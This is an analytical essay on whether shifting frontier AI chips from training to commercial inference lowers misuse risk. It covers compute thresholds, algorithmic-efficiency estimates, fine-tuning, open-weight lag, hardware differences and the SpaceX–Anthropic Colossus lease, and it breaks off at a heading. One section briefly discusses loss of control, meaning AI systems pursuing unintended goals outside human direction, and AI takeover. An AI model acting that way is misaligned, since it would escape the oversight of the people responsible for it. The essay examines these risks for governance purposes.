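# Whether Moving Frontier AI Compute to Commercial Work Reduces Misuse Risk

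## The claim and what it assumes

Frontier AI compute is the chips, networks and data centres that companies use to develop the most capable AI models. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and policy groups proposed several plans for slowing that development, many of which would leave the machines running. Companies would train fewer new models, or none, and use the same chips to serve paying customers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for example, discusses a kind of halt in which developers would have to stop frontier research but could keep serving their existing models.

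Repurposing means moving compute from frontier AI development to commercial work. It seems to offer a simple protection against misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do damage. If the chips that would have trained the next dangerous model are used to serve customers instead, nobody trains that model, so nobody can misuse it.

There is a good argument for this claim, because a model that is never trained avoids two problems with relying on rules about how AI is used. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives these problems as reasons why such rules would not be enough against the most severe harms. First, a single copy of a finished model runs on relatively little hardware, so authorities will struggle to find every copy, especially after a theft or a release on the internet. Second, one harmful output, such as the design of a pathogen,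 can spread far beyond where it was produced.

The claim assumes that the dangerous model does not already exist and that nobody else will train it on other machines. It also assumes that the repurposed chips will stay on commercial work, and that this work will not include building or modifying dangerous models.

### Training, inference and units of compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. The biggest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. Training is the computation that sets the weights. Software processes enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights step by step to improve the model's predictions. Developers usually change the weights again in later rounds, such as fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples.

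Inference means running the finished model on a user's input to produce an answer. The weights stay fixed and are stored in a computer file, so anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the file.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and researchers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, respectively. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often express the computing power of a fleet of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it.

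The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, sets limits in both units. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored facilities. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak in a number format common in training. If a job achieves 40% of that speed, 16 chips need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. A small unmonitored group of chips could therefore do a fair amount of small-scale training, but it could not approach the upper limit in any useful time.

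### Compute as a point of control

Regulating chips is an indirect way to limit what people do with models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that international rules would ideally ban dangerous development and deployment directly, but that this is impractical at present because people understand the dangers too poorly. The report therefore falls back on a proxy, checking that AI chips are not being used for large training runs.

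Sastry and colleagues make what is now the standard case for governing AI through compute. They credit T. Hwang with being among the first to highlight compute's significance, in 2018. They compare compute with the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) and find it the easiest to govern, for four reasons.

Compute is detectable because frontier work takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Compute is excludable because two users cannot use the same processing capacity at once, and whoever holds a chip can deny others access to it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Very few suppliers make it. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer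 TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, while Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors.

Detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentrated supply here describe the hardware, which most repurposing does not change. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models run in it, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the owner would have to monitor and report this. Concentrated supply gives governments leverage over chips not yet made, but much less over those already installed. Trained models are much harder to govern than chips. Sastry and colleagues rate them low on detectability and quantifiability, and only medium on excludability. The case for controlling AI through compute is therefore strongest before a dangerous model exists and much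 weaker afterwards.

Compute is also only a rough measure of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year, which is why their proposed treaty would restrict research as well as chips. Some harmful uses may need far less computation to begin with. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump has since revoked, required companies to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

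### Four forms of repurposing

Proposals and business deals lump together four arrangements that put different people in charge of the machines. Training could resume much more easily under some than under others.

- The same operator reassigns jobs. One way to require this is an inference floor, a rule that a company must spend at least a stated share of its compute on serving outside customers, such as the 70% that AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers as an example. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate their version with two specimen disclosures: research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing and 20% with it, when 51% goes to serving customers. The operator keeps the machines, the staff and the software, and could undo the change by scheduling different jobs.
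- The operator leases the cluster to another firm, as SpaceX did with its Colossus 1 data centre in the deal that Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported. The tenant now chooses the jobs, within whatever the contract allows, and the owner can take the machines back when the lease ends.
- The operator sells the chips. Control over their use passes to the buyer along with the hardware. A promise by the seller not to train on them means nothing after the sale unless a contract or a law binds the buyer too, and the buyer may move them to another country.
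- Someone physically alters the machines so that they can run models but can no longer practically train them. AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, calls this inference-only retrofitting and recommends preparing it for a future international agreement.

Replacing chips is closely related to physically altering them. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, who helped write an October 2026 proposal for a "hardwired" pause of about ten years. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which restrict the operations that training needs. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the same group add that the older chips would leave service once production of the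 new ones had grown. Some of the new chips could have the weights of one approved model built into their circuits.

Of these arrangements, only alteration and replacement change what the hardware can do. Chips that are reassigned, leased or sold remain as capable of training as before.

The word "commercial" can also mislead, because it covers both inference for paying users and renting out machines on which customers run their own jobs. According to Sastry and colleagues, most AI development takes place on chips that the developer rents through the cloud. A cluster's owner can therefore count it as fully in commercial service while a tenant trains a new model on it. The inference floor that AI Futures Project describes avoids this problem by counting only inference for outside customers. A lease or sale has no such limit unless the contract includes one.

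### Three capacities for misuse

How repurposing compute affects misuse depends on whether the misuser needs a new model, a modified version of an existing one, or a large amount of running time on a model that already suits them.

Repurposing most directly reduces the capacity to train new models. Mint estimates that a training run significantly beyond GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A large cluster is not available for such a run while it serves customers. But hardly any criminal or terrorist group could assemble that many chips. These groups usually get a frontier model by buying access to, downloading or stealing one that a company has trained. Repurposing therefore helps against them by delaying or preventing the developer's next model. It helps more directly against a government that might train a model for its own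 hostile purposes, provided that the government would otherwise have used the repurposed chips.

Sastry and colleagues noted in February 2024 that fine-tuning an existing model, like similar enhancements, typically needs much less compute than the initial training, and that post-training changes that take little compute can make a model less safe. Developers now put far more compute into the later stages of training a frontier model, but removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes much less. A misuser could do it on a few rented or privately owned chips, regardless of whether a giant cluster elsewhere was training models or serving customers, so repurposing can leave this capacity untouched. Even the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, which is stricter than any inference floor, would leave groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored.

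Moving compute to commercial work may increase the capacity to run a model at scale. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that one copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, but a service with many users needs thousands. A developer that moves its training chips to inference can serve more customers, raise their usage limits or run more copies at once. The great majority of users would get a better service, but people who want to send fraudulent messages in bulk or search many computer systems for weaknesses could also run the model more.

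The effect of the extra running time will depend on the type of harm. Sastry and colleagues expect a model's impact, good and bad, to rise with how widely people use it, though they note that some single uses could be far more consequential than others. Someone who needs a handful of correct answers about a pathogen gains little from a larger data centre, because producing them takes little compute. An attacker who wants thousands of copies working in parallel gains more, if he can get past the provider's checks. The provider can refuse requests and close accounts on a hosted service, but it can't do this for a copy that runs on somebody else's machines.

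### Misuse and loss of control

Most proposals to shift compute away from training were mainly meant to address loss of control rather than misuse. Loss of control means harm by AI systems that act outside human direction, for example because training gave them goals that nobody intended. In misuse, a person with harmful aims uses a system that does what they ask.

Scher and colleagues call their proposed halt "primarily motivated by concerns about misalignment and AI takeover" and list misuse among the other risks it would reduce. AI Futures Project focuses on existential risk, and its worked example concerns an irreversible takeover by AI. A footnote mentions safeguards against catastrophic use by people as one of several other reasons for going slower. The group's plan for a US-China agreement prioritises a ban on rapid "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems automate AI research.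 According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about that plan, data centres serving customers would remain private, while those training frontier models would have to publish their activity.

This emphasis makes sense for loss of control, which could begin inside a company with a new system that no customer has ever used. Taking compute away from development addresses that risk close to its source. But a misuser is quite likely to be a customer, or someone who has gained access to a customer's account. Repurposing moves compute from the company's researchers to the public, a small part of which intends harm. An estimate of how much a plan lowers the risk of AI takeover therefore cannot be used as an estimate of how much it lowers the risk of misuse.

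A separate argument is that slowing development reduces misuse risk by leaving more time to build safeguards before a new model arrives. Anthropic gave a partly similar reason in November 2026 when it postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), the company first wanted stronger safeguards and closer alignment with human values. It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, monitoring and related teams, though smaller research runs continued. The benefit comes from the work people do during the delay, and using chips to serve customers in the meantime earns revenue but does not produce safeguards. Extra time will not always be enough. Scher and colleagues think that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker so strongly that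 adequate defence may be infeasible.

The time argument also does not apply to a model that is already in use. Scher and colleagues say that if a trained system could cause catastrophic harm through inference, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures than the ones they propose. In that case, a plan that stops training and uses the idle chips to serve customers would add capacity for inference, which would itself need controls.

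## How much compute a dangerous model needs

Moving a cluster to commercial work can stop someone from training a dangerous model only if the model needs a cluster of about that size, as the most capable models do. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) used about 2 × 10^25. Training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same rate and calculates that, if it held until 2030, the largest runs would use about 3,000 times as much compute as today's.

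There appears to be no public estimate for GPT-6 Astra or the other closed frontier models of 2026, so the maximum may well be higher. Analysts usually calculate training compute from the size of the model and its training data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses the standard approximation of six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Where developers disclosed too little for this calculation, Epoch AI has inferred some models' compute from their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Estimates made this way assume that capability rises with compute, so they cannot be used to test that assumption.

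### Compute as a proxy for danger

The figure for Grok 4 is the compute one company used for one of the leading general models of 2025. A dangerous model could need much less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the size of a pre-training run (the first and usually largest stage of training) is only sometimes a proxy for risk, and that agreements may later have to cover inference and the later stages of training as well.

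Training compute is a loose proxy for a model's capability. Mertens and colleagues related the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to the models' training compute, release date and developer. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across all the models. Even among models from the same developer, and after allowing for release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. On a set of hard mathematics problems the gap was 186-fold, which Mertens and colleagues think may reflect some developers' deliberate focus on mathematics. This is indirect evidence that a developer who concentrated on one harmful skill, such as finding flaws in software, might need far less compute than a general-purpose threshold implies.

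A threshold also has to allow for what people do with a model after it is trained. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm, even if it is harmless as released. He adds that newer "reasoning" models give better results when they run for longer. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore differ in capability depending on how much inference the user can run. Barnett notes that if dangerous results took a lot of inference, only large clusters could produce them.

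### The falling cost of a fixed capability

The compute needed to train a model with a given dangerous capability falls as developers find better algorithms and prepare better data. Researchers account for this with "effective compute", the actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If this year's methods are three times as efficient as last year's, a training run of 10^25 FLOP gives the result that 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have given a year ago. Everyone who has measured the rate of improvement finds it fast, but their estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

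The most cited estimate of algorithmic progress comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho, now at Epoch AI. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Ho's paper covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about a 2.7-fold reduction each year, usually rounded to three. The paper's statistical model assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* shows that the resulting estimate is too low if developers with better algorithms also tend to use more compute, and too high if they tend to use less.

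Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different route. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and then related capability C to training compute F by

C = k log F + b

where k is the benefit from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To separate the two, they needed models of different sizes built by the same recipe, and they had enough data for only three families, all from Meta's Llama series. These gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The result depends heavily on the choice of family. The first two Llama generations gave fivefold and fourfold, Llama 3.1 gave twentyfold, and the full range ran from no improvement at all to fiftyfold.

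The highest estimates of how fast compute requirements fall come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to repeat a result falls after someone first achieves it. For each score on a composite benchmark index, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The median across score levels is a sixteenfold fall each year, and a weighted average is about sixtyfold.

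These lines are based on few models. The yearly rates for single score levels range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and a critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When the author excluded them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell to 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections still stand, including that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and that reasoning models move some of the compute from training to inference. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

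The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Ho's 2024 paper looked only at pre-training, while MIRI's figure includes gains from later stages of training. MIRI also counts models that learned from the outputs of stronger ones, which Ho and colleagues leave out of their main estimate. The broader measure is more relevant to misuse, since someone who wants a dangerous model will use whatever help is available. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviews this evidence, calls it "pretty shoddy", and guesses that the real rate is around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

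Even the slower rates compound quickly. The last column of the table shows how long it would take for a capability that needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP today to need only 10^24, the limit above which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate | Compute needed after three years | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho's 2024 paper | 1.9 × 10^25 | 5.7 years |
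| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central figure | 2.3 × 10^24 | 3.5 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 5 × 10^23 | 2.7 years |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 1.2 × 10^23 | 2.2 years |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 2.3 × 10^21 | 1.5 years |

The lower rows are less reliable because they apply over three years a rate that MIRI measured over about two. Single cases can show a larger drop in compute. On the index that MIRI used, Grok 4 scored at least 65 in July 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model, scored 65.9 that September after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training, about 130 times less than the estimate for Grok 4. xAI may have used its compute inefficiently, and the score covers only what the index tests. But a threshold set at Grok 4's training compute would have missed a model with a similar score less than three months later.

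### Whether efficiency gains reach small runs

The table assumes that efficiency improves equally for large and small training runs, but some evidence suggests that it does not. In experiments described by Epoch AI, Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that pattern holds at larger scales, much of the measured progress came from developers applying a few good ideas to ever bigger runs, and someone with a small cluster would benefit much less. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated their conclusions to 10^23 FLOP.

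If algorithmic progress depends on large training runs, limiting those runs by repurposing compute could restrain capabilities for longer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them, so capabilities would eventually stagnate if compute stopped growing. The paper also offers a less reassuring explanation for this dependence, that researchers developed methods suited to large runs because they had the compute for them. With less compute, they might look for methods that suit small runs.

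Models of modest ability now take much less compute to train. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold among major developers in at most a little over two years, and nearly 8,000-fold when they included smaller developers. Better data probably explains much of this drop. Ho thinks most efficiency gains may come from data, including text written by stronger models, and small developers can use such data too.

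### Fine-tuning and distillation

The comparison so far has been between models trained from scratch. A misuser can avoid most of the compute this requires by starting with weights someone else has trained.

By the six-operations rule, fine-tuning an open-weight model with 100 billion weights on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of several hundred books, takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP. That is about one eight-millionth of the estimate for Grok 4. A job of this size can change how a model behaves or sharpen a skill it already has, but building substantially new abilities takes more. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that, for most of the models in MIRI's dataset, all the stages after pre-training together used less than a tenth of the pre-training compute. For a model like DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a tenth would be nearly 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is beyond the reach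 of most criminal groups but less than a thousandth of the compute used in the largest known run.

Techniques discovered after a model's release can also make it more capable. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate by Tom Davidson and colleagues that a single technique applied after pre-training usually improves a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 30 times would. The gains from different techniques do not simply multiply, and a recent model will already have many of them. Still, a developer who judges an open-weight model safe to publish is partly guessing about methods not yet invented, and cannot recall the weights if the guess is wrong.

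In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, the language model BERT, with 40% fewer weights and took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. If the same ratio held for Grok 4, which is far from certain, the student would still need about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, not much less than GPT-4's training took. Small groups could not afford that. Further training an open-weight model on the teacher's answers costs less, closer to the cost of ordinary fine-tuning.

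The 3% figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but doesn't give access to higher ones. It also requires the teacher's outputs, which the teacher's owner can restrict. Anthropic, for example, reportedly cut off OpenAI employees' access to its Claude models. A company that moves chips from training to serving customers delays its next teacher model but can sell more output from its current one.

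### How far open-weight models trail

Downloading an open-weight model takes no training compute, so many misusers are limited mainly by how soon a frontier capability appears in one. Epoch AI measures this mainly with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

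The lag seems to be longer for attacks on computer systems. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months and listed GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model on cyber tasks. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated the lag on such tasks at four to seven months.

The general figure of four months may be too short. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate, which would make it nearly eight months. Private tests may overstate the gap, however, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies whose versions of the open models may perform worse than the originals. The newsletter Interconnects argues that standard tests give every model the same simple tools,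 whereas developers train their models to work with more elaborate software, so the scores may not reflect how well either kind of model does in practice.

A lag of four to eight months is short compared with the proposed pauses and slowdowns. If open-weight developers kept training while the leading companies served customers, the open-weight developers could soon match the last frontier models, and anyone could then download the result. After that, their progress would probably slow. MIRI says they catch up quickly partly through distillation and partly because they know somebody has already succeeded. If the frontier stood still, they would have neither advantage in developing new capabilities.

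### What a delay at the frontier is worth

The best argument for moving large clusters out of training is that people find ways to reach a capability with less compute only after someone has reached it with more. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the top-scoring models to compute. Over the period they studied, the training compute of those models rose nearly 5,000-fold, while shared improvements in methods contributed a factor of only 7.5. If the first model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon needs a bigger training run than any so far, preventing that run delays the capability for everyone, including the people who would have copied it later.

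Sastry and colleagues pointed out that a finished model is much harder to control than the chips that trained it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up only about one terabyte, and nobody yet has a reliable way to prove to outsiders that every copy has been deleted.

The figures from Ho and colleagues give a rough estimate of how long cutting compute would delay the frontier. With k at 0.168, cutting the compute of a frontier run to a third would lower its capability by about 0.18 units on their scale. The frontier has been rising by about 0.55 units a year, so the cut would delay progress by about four months. A cut to a tenth would delay it by about eight months, or six to ten across the values of k from the three Llama families. After that, even if compute stopped growing,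 better methods could still add about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), a little over half the recent rate.

That estimate leaves out any effect of repurposing compute on research into better methods. It also assumes that compute still matters as much as it did for the Llama models, which is doubtful because, as Ho observes, capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute. Barnett thinks that governments wanting to restrain AI progress for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research too.

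All of these delays also assume that every leading developer takes part. According to Ho and colleagues, the ten most capable models in late 2025 came from companies that included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and were within about 0.2 units of one another, or four or five months of progress at the recent rate. If only one company moved its whole training fleet to commercial work, it would delay its own next model, but a competitor could reach the same capability within months.

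## What training hardware can still do once it serves customers

A company that moves its training chips to commercial work delays its next model only while the chips stay there. How quickly they could return to training depends first on the hardware. Most large clusters consist of Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units), general-purpose chips that handle both training and inference. However, the two jobs place different demands on the hardware, and an operator who wanted to keep a cluster from training would have to make use of those differences.

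### What each job needs from the machine

Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so both need fast arithmetic units. For each token, training performs six operations per weight. Two run the model forward to make a prediction, and four calculate how to change the weights. Inference performs only the first two.

Training also keeps a chip's arithmetic units busier than answering users does. The training text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens together. A model answering a user produces one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. The chip must fetch the weights from memory again for every token. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. With weights stored in two bytes each, answering a single user takes about one operation per byte, which would leave more than 99%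 of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Providers therefore answer many users together, using each fetch for all of them. Even then, memory speed often limits inference, while training depends more on arithmetic.

Training a model takes more memory than running it (inference). Besides the weights, the chips must hold the calculated change to each weight and running averages of earlier changes. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight, against one or two for inference. Training a model with 100 billion weights therefore takes 1.6 terabytes, or 20 H100s, before counting intermediate results. Inference takes two or three H100s, plus some memory for the text of each conversation. A large training cluster has far more memory than one copy of a model needs for either job.

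A model that doesn't fit on one chip has to run on several, which exchange results many times for each token. Fast links within a server or rack make this possible. H100 servers usually link eight GPUs, and racks of the newer GB200 link 72. Serving large models requires these links about as much as training them does, so an operator who switched to commercial work would keep the links.

The interconnect that links racks across a cluster is the main expensive component that training uses fully and text inference mostly doesn't. In a large training run, thousands of chips process different pieces of text, then combine the weight changes they have calculated before starting the next step. For a model with 100 billion weights, that means exchanging about 200 gigabytes every few seconds. Separate copies of a model serving customers don't need to exchange weight changes, and the text they produce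 takes up little bandwidth. A group of 128 chips producing 1,000 tokens a second per chip would output about half a megabyte a second. Some services do need fast links over short distances, because they spread one model over several racks or read prompts on one set of machines and write answers on another.

An operator can change the software without changing the hardware. Training software divides the work among chips, saves progress and recovers when a chip fails, while serving software groups users' requests and decides which machine handles them. A company that has trained models before already has training software.

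### Reinforcement learning as inference

Training differs most from serving customers during pre-training, and much less during reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily in the later stages. In reinforcement learning, the model runs inference to attempt mathematics problems, programming tasks and the like. A checking program or another model scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

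Adjusting a model's weights takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, while generating the token takes two. But generation uses the chips less efficiently. If generation ran at 5% of the chips' peak speed and weight adjustment at 35%, generation would take about 70% of the chip time even if the developer trained on every attempt the model generated. The share would be higher if the developer discarded some attempts.

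In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate a model's attempts at problems don't have to exchange weight changes with each other. They receive updated weights from time to time and send back text. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion weights this way, using contributors' machines in different places to generate the attempts. A fleet set up to serve customers could therefore do much of reinforcement learning without any change to its hardware, while a far smaller cluster adjusted the weights. The fleet could do this at night, when customers send fewer requests.

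Commercial work can also supply training data. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its 2026 share offering, describes an agreement to provide compute to Cursor, which makes software for programmers. SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the Grok models, and expects data from programmers' use of Cursor to improve Grok's training.

### Chips built for inference

Some chips suit inference much better than training, but most of them can still be used for training. The table gives their makers' published figures, with arithmetic speed in the 16-bit number format common in training.

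| Chip | Arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | Memory | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 80 GB | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | 141 GB | 4.8 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 |
| Groq, first generation | 188 | 0.23 GB | 80 |

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within US limits on chip exports to China. It has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but more and faster memory and equally fast links within a server. It can generate answers about as quickly as an H100, but is slower at processing long prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic. For training, replacing one H100 would take almost seven H20s, which makes training more expensive but still possible. At 35% utilisation, 220,000 H20s would match GPT-4's training compute in about 20 days and Grok 4's in about 17 months.

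Groq's chips are much less suited to training. Each has a very small amount of extremely fast on-chip memory, so holding a model with 100 billion weights, at one byte each, takes more than 400 chips. Training it at 16 bytes per weight would take about 7,000, not counting memory for intermediate results. The chips do arithmetic faster than the H20, so an owner with enough of them might manage some training, but would first have to write much of the software.

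Cerebras builds a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, with 44 GB of on-chip memory. Its fast inference has attracted customers, but Cerebras originally designed its machines for training and has trained language models on them. It would be a mistake for a rule to class them as inference chips because customers now use them for inference.

A chip that serves models well but that even a determined government couldn't practically use to train them would have to be deliberately designed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists inference-only chips among the technologies whose development must start early. The chips in the "hardwired" pause proposal of October 2026 would also have to be designed and manufactured before they could replace existing hardware. For now, the compute that moves to commercial work is general-purpose GPUs, which can still train models.

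### The Colossus 1 lease

The largest such move so far involved Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Elon Musk's company xAI converted a former home-appliance factory into the data centre in 2024. Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* reports that it was meant to train Grok. According to The Information, the site came to house one of the world's largest clusters for training AI. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in early 2026, says the first cluster came online in 122 days. The site had 100,000 GPUs at launch and later grew to 220,000, according to ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Signs SpaceX Colossus 1 Data Center to Boost Capacity* (2026).

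On 6 May 2026 SpaceX leased all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected 300 megawatts of capacity and would use it to answer requests from Pro and Max subscribers to its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic also doubled the number of requests users of its programming tool, Claude Code, could make in each five-hour period.

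Anthropic planned to use the machines to serve subscribers, but they could still do other work. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) advertised the cluster as suitable for training and fine-tuning as well as inference. SpaceX's published summary of the agreements states that the customer keeps ownership of its AI models, and it mentions no restriction to inference or anything else that would stop Anthropic from training on some of the chips.

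Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), citing SpaceX's filing of 20 May, reported a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in the first two months. By then the deal had grown to include the newer Colossus 2, although some accounts treat the price as the rent for Colossus 1 alone. SpaceX gives the capacity across both as about 325,000 GPUs. After the first three months, either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

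Barchart quotes Musk as calling the deal a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice "thereafter". This may well be the same minimum term as in the prospectus, since three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, though Barchart takes the two descriptions to be contradictory.

The companies have since enlarged the deal and postponed the earliest date either can end it. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report from September, put Anthropic's possible spending at up to $84.5 billion. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that the maximum had reached $120.5 billion by late October, and that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Neither company can give notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. After that, the 90-day notice rule applies again,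 so the contracts could end between April and June 2027 at the earliest.

These commitments are short for a cluster of this size. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) points out that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable. Musk has said that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. Infobae had heard of no cancellation notice by mid-November.

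In its prospectus, SpaceX says the arrangement allows it to reassign the capacity to its own projects if needed. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes a letter in which SpaceX told the US securities regulator that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or used for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to make redeployment sound easy, because it was arguing that it didn't depend on Anthropic and so didn't have to file the contracts. But there is little about the hardware that gives reason to doubt the claim.

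The lease also didn't remove xAI from frontier training. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick thought it might, and called the deal "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier model". According to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Musk replied in effect that SpaceX could spare the cluster because it had already moved training to Colossus 2. SpaceX says it is training Grok 5 there.

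### Whether Colossus 1 was bad at training

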